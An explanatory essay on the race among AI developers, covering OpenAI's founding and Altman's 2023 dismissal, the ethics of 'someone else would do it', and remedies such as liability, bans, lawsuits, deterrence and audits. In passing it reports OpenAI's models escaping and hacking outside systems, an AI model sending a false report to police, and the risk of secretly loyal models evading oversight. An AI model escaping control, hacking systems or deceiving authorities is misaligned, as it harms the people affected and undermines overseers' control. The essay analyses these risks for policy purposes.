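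OpenAI's founders wanted a safer alternative to Google, but Google continued its own research, and one result of OpenAI's work was that Google hurried. By 2021 Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA, but it did not release it widely, partly because the system was unreliable and mistakes could hurt the company's reputation. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February 2023, Satya Nadella, the head of OpenAI's partner Microsoft, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public the following month.

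Competition changed OpenAI too. When the founders announced it as a non-profit in December 2015, they said it would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Three years later Musk said in an email that it had no chance of being relevant compared with Google without billions of dollars a year. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could pay investors and took $1 billion from Microsoft. Google's spending put real pressure on OpenAI, but the founders had chosen to compete with Google to build AGI first.

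Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. Their departure did not stop OpenAI, which replaced them well enough to launch ChatGPT within two years, and Anthropic became another company at the frontier. Anthropic also gave its rivals a model for their safety policies, a benefit that has to be weighed against the extra competition.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude, is a good test of whether another actor would step in if one stopped. The company says in its *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT only months later, that autumn, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

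But Google was also holding back. If OpenAI had waited too, the public race might have started considerably later. When several companies can release a product, the least patient one sets the date. If each independently has an 80% chance of waiting a year, the chance that all of them wait is 51% with three companies and 11% with ten. Each new company therefore makes it less likely that all of them will wait, even if it is as careful as the others. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic joined an existing race, but by adding companies to it, they also helped reduce what any one company can achieve by waiting.

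### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By Sunday night it had chosen Emmett Shear, a founder of the video site Twitch, to replace him. The leading AI company was briefly run by someone who wanted much slower progress. Two months earlier, Shear had said publicly that if AI was developing at a speed of ten, it should slow to one or two.

He had almost no chance to act on that view. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Most of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign. In it they threatened to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which they said had promised jobs to everyone. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the letter. By Tuesday night Altman had agreed to return, with a mostly new board.

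If OpenAI's board had refused to reinstate Sam Altman, the work would probably have continued at Microsoft, which had the money, the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology. Moving the staff would still have taken time, perhaps months, and some would have gone elsewhere. The employees never had to carry out their threat to resign, so we can't know how many would have left.

Sutskever testified in *Musk v. OpenAI* that the board also discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He recalled that when executives warned that the company might collapse without Altman, director Helen Toner answered that this could be consistent with OpenAI's mission. Her answer makes sense if the collapse would have slowed dangerous work, but much less sense if nearly all the staff had moved to Microsoft, which had no such mission.

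The episode is only an indirect test of whether a company can stop for safety's sake, because the board's stated complaint was Altman's lack of candour, and Shear said it had not dismissed him over any specific disagreement about safety. A board that had spent months explaining a specific danger to the staff might have kept more of their support. The directors had the legal power to change the chief executive, but they had not won over employees, investors or Microsoft, all of whom had strong reasons to want the company to continue as before.

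Sutskever and OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, both left in 2024 and founded AI companies. Musk had already started xAI. People who lose an argument at OpenAI have repeatedly gone on to compete with the company, which is one reason a change of leader does little to slow the industry.

### "If I don't, someone worse will"

Philosophers were discussing the excuse that someone else would do it anyway long before anyone applied it to AI. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs a job and is offered one developing chemical and biological weapons. George opposes the work, but if he refuses the job, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Someone who cares only about consequences would apparently have to tell George to accept. Williams thought this overlooked a person's special responsibility for what he himself does.

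Jonathan Glover took the excuse more seriously. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he examined it on the assumption that acts are judged by their consequences. He distinguished the excuse that somebody else will do the job from the excuse that one's own contribution is too small to matter.

Glover's best-known example concerns the second version. A hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each bandit steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total, which is still a whole lunch. An engineer who is one of thousands at an AI company could reason like the bandits, and the same reply would apply.

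The first version depends on a factual claim, and the cases above show how it can fail. The other person may not exist, as with the German bomb. They may exist but take longer, and the delay may be valuable. Or they may do the work anyway, in which case joining in adds to the danger. Glover also pointed out that refusing can influence other people, so its effect may be larger than it first appears.

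Suppose a new company would add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, and a careless rival would add three. Founding the new company reduces the risk only if it has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping the rival out of the field. If its arrival also makes existing companies hurry, adding another point of risk, that chance has to be more than two in three. Altman's argument in 2015 left out this step. Even if someone would have built AGI anyway, OpenAI could make the result safer only by displacing Google or changing how Google behaved, and its early effect was to speed Google up.

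The excuse that someone else would step in is most convincing from someone filling an existing job at a company with many qualified applicants. It is much weaker from a founder, who creates a competitor that might never have existed, or from one of the few people who could persuade a government or an investor to spend billions.

Even if another actor would have stepped in, the one that acted is still responsible. Someone who steals an unlocked bicycle is a thief even if the next person would have taken it. Suppose two companies each release a system that would have caused the same disaster on its own. Each can truthfully say that its own restraint would have changed nothing. If that excused them both, nobody would be responsible for a disaster that two companies had knowingly risked. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act that makes nobody worse off on its own can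 still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. Blame also depends on what people knew and intended, as it does on the legal scale of fault, and a rival's willingness to do the same thing changes neither.

Replaceability can still affect what someone ought to do. If George takes the job and quietly slows the research, he may do more good than by refusing. But this justifies taking the job only while he behaves better than his replacement would. OpenAI's 2018 charter followed this logic by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and start assisting it. The same argument justifies Anthropic's founders only if they were more careful than the people who would otherwise have taken their place.

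## What each explanation recommends

A remedy may achieve little if it addresses the wrong cause. Dismissing a reckless chief executive does little if the successor faces the same pressure from rivals, and a safety standard for companies won't stop a president who wants to use AI to stay in power. The table shows which cause each of five recent measures mainly addresses and the measure's legal status in early December 2026.

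| Measure | Main cause it addresses | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord on safety controls and audits | Conduct of individual companies | Voluntary; six companies have signed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Competition among developers | Bill in the US Congress; not law |
| Lawsuit by four non-profits against five companies | Decisions of those companies | Filed in a California court; untested |
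| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | Investor pressure and control of one company | Part of the company's own structure |
| Manchester Compact | Rivalry among states | British proposal; binds nobody |

### Changing everyone's incentives at once

The simplest structural remedy is a penalty for developers who accelerate. In the RAND game where the shared loss from a disaster is 1, each side gains 1 by accelerating if its rival holds back and 2 if its rival accelerates. Suppose the two sides are companies and a regulator fines any company that accelerates. If the fine is worth more than 2, each company does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Both then get 6 instead of 5, and nobody pays the fine. But if the regulator catches only a quarter of violations, the fine has to be worth more than 8.

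Borders matter because, with the same numbers, if only one of two countries fines its developers, those developers hold back and get 3, while the foreign developers accelerate and get 7.

Liability law would make developers pay for the harm they cause and leave them to decide which precautions are worthwhile. It works badly for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but if the developer is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it sold shares to the public, its expected loss is only $15 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts could partly solve this problem by awarding punitive damages for smaller accidents that might easily have been much worse.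 The escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 might be such a case.

The most ambitious structural proposal in the United States is the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. Since the rules would cover every developer in the country, no American company could legally get ahead by ignoring them.

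The wording needs work, because the summary's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also prohibits any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already do this, so the bill might outlaw existing products. Casar has since suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. That would affect fewer products but might be harder to enforce, because it is easier for an inspector to find a large data centre than to determine how much of a new model was designed by other models.

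Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and President Trump could veto a new version.

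American law can't stop a Chinese laboratory, so the bill also directs the government to seek international agreements. Inspectors could enforce such an agreement for a while by counting chips and visiting data centres. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, let people build superintelligence with widely available hardware. Suppose a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and better methods halve that number every year. After five years it would take about 3,000 chips, and after ten years about 100, which would fit in an ordinary office building. Limits on hardware therefore delay the danger, and the delay is much more useful if governments use it to make AI safer.

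### Choosing and restraining the people in charge

Althaus and Baumann want researchers to develop tests for malevolence that people can't easily fake. Even an imperfect test could help. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidates for powerful jobs are malevolent, and a test catches 16 of them but also wrongly flags 98 of the others. Choosing only from people who pass would cut the chance of a malevolent appointment from 2% to about 0.5%. Most of the people excluded would not be malevolent, which might be acceptable for a few very powerful jobs with many good applicants. But founders of AI companies didn't apply for their jobs, and a test for malevolence would not catch a well-meaning person who takes large risks because rivals are close behind.

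Whistleblower protection doesn't require anyone to judge a leader's character in advance. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Legal protection makes it safer for employees to take such warnings to a regulator. California has protected some safety staff at large AI developers since January 2026. But such protection does little good unless the people whistleblowers tell have the power to act.

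Lawsuits can force companies to answer to outsiders. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a series of incidents, including a false report that an AI model sent to the Philadelphia police. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded.

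The plaintiffs face a difficult case because this Californian law requires private plaintiffs to show that they have lost money or property themselves, and harm from a future catastrophe would not count. If they won, the order would slow five major competitors at once, which is closer to a structural remedy than a suit against one company. But it would not bind Chinese companies, and engineers could leave for an American company that was not a defendant. The suit could be useful even if it failed. *Musk v. OpenAI* made public the emails in which OpenAI's founders discussed their motives, and this case could produce similar evidence if it reaches the exchange of documents.

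Anthropic has tried to limit the power of its investors. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they formed. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

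This structure should make it easier for Anthropic to accept a costly delay, because shareholders can't vote out the people who ordered it. It also makes the company's conduct depend heavily on seven people. If they became reckless, the trust could use its majority on the board to restrain them, but OpenAI's experience in 2023 suggests that directors also need support from staff and investors. Whoever won that dispute would still have to compete with OpenAI and Google.

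Public shareholders are only one source of such pressure. Basu reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". At the same time, the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

### Deterrence, arms control and keeping a lead

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps bombing data centres if those failed. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

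The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the sabotage is very likely to work. Suppose success would be worth 100 to a state and the project costs 20. The state should go ahead unless its rivals have more than an 80% chance of stopping it. The historical evidence for sabotage isn't encouraging. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. An AI developer could also recover from sabotage if it kept copies of its models in several places. Bombing would do more damage, but both the United States and China could respond with nuclear weapons.

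Timing is another weakness. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before the dangerous system exists and might mistake a large commercial model for a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on how they would escalate, opening projects to inspection and building data centres far from cities. These precautions are sensible, but states willing to accept inspections might be able to agree on limits, which would reduce the need for sabotage. Deterrence looks more useful as a backup to an agreement than as a substitute. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, also leave room for carefully designed deterrence alongside cooperation.

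Under arms control, each state gives up a possible advantage in return for its rivals doing the same. Roussel and colleagues' model shows that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest. But cheating has to be detected early. If a state could gain a decisive lead by cheating for six months, inspectors would have to catch it soon enough for others to respond within that time.

The Manchester Compact is at a much earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), a statement from the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Disclosure could reduce the fear that a rival is secretly ahead, and the United States and China have already agreed to a channel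 for AI incidents. But a general promise to keep humans in control would not limit anyone's training runs. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated AI law in Britain.

Others think the safest course is for one country to stay well ahead. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should compete fiercely because it could use part of a large lead to make superintelligence safe. Armstrong and colleagues' race model gives this some support, since a leader with a larger margin takes more precautions. But a country that is 12 months ahead would use up its lead after two generations of AI if each needed an extra six months of safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that catastrophe could come long after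 the first AGI, so one careful launch would not be enough.

The strategy also carries the risks of theft and attack that Katzke and Futerman describe, and it assumes that the leading country will use its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because the Trump administration has shown much more interest in dominance than in whether superintelligence would do what people want.

### One project or several developers

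Merging every frontier developer into one project would end the race among them, but it would also remove the rivals who might expose or resist an attempt to seize power with AI. A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose that competing developers have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and a 1% chance of letting someone seize permanent power. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the two outcomes are equally bad and never happen together.

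| Arrangement | Chance of accident | Chance of seizure of power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | 20% | 1% | 21% |
| Several developers under one binding limit | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Single project | 8% | Unknown | 8% plus the unknown |

The single project is safer than unrestrained competition if its leaders have less than a 13% chance of seizing power, but safer than several developers under a binding limit only if that chance is below 3%. If competition caused so little of the accident risk that merging reduced that risk only to 17%, the single project would be more dangerous than the binding limit even with perfectly trustworthy leaders. So the case for merging is strongest when competition causes most of the danger and regulators can't control several developers at once.

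The answer also depends on who runs the project. An American government project would end the race among American companies, but it would alarm China and put the most powerful AI under one president. An international project would threaten other states less, though governments failed to agree on one for atomic energy in 1946.

The American committee that drafted the original atomic plan wanted to spread nuclear plants among different countries, so that a government that seized the plants on its territory would gain no decisive advantage. An AI project could likewise divide its computers among several countries and require the consent of more than one government for the largest training runs. The safeguard would be weaker for AI, because a thief can copy a finished model but not a uranium plant. The project would also need inspectors who did not report to its director, since a director with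 a secretly loyal model could get around the rules on who controls the computers.

A common limit on several developers seems a better place to start than a single project. It removes much of the reason to hurry while leaving people outside each developer with enough expertise and computing power to notice an abuse. If the limit proved impossible to enforce, governments could still merge the developers, but they might be unable to break up a single project that had become too powerful.

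### Measures that help under every explanation

Some safety measures, such as sharing methods for making AI obedient, help under one explanation and hurt under another. No state wants its rival to lose control, which is why the United States gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing AI safety research for the same reason. This could reduce accidents in a race, but if the methods make AI obey whoever operates it, they would also help a would-be dictator who feared that AI might refuse orders.

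Outside checks have no such obvious drawback. A company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to cut corners. Auditors can look for a hidden loyalty or for warnings that managers ignored, and inspectors can reassure one state that another isn't secretly building superintelligence. But no single check will do all of this. A test of a finished model may reveal that it helps hackers without showing who ordered its training or whether a larger model is running elsewhere.

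The White House accord relies heavily on audits. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

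In December the companies agreed to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have held a board committee meeting by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

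If the auditors check only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, a company with lax controls could pass. They also need access to models that the company uses internally but has not released, since these could escape or help the company's leaders seize power. Some of the measurements that a ban on self-improvement would need are already possible. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research.

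Money can compromise an auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and slightly more for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding enormous debts. AI companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, and a strict auditor may lose the contract. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the auditors and charging the companies a fee.

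Secrecy also makes a check less useful. In September 2026 a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier AI, arguing that the process should be transparent (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Auditors may have to withhold details that would help hackers, but rivals can't judge whether a company is being careful if they don't know what the auditors tested.

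China's government is also unlikely to trust an auditor that an American company hired under an agreement with the White House. For checks to ease the rivalry between the two countries, each would have to admit inspectors whom the other trusted. The inspectors would need a way to confirm what a data centre was training without exposing its secrets to the other country, and each government would have to be ready to respond if the inspectors found a violation.
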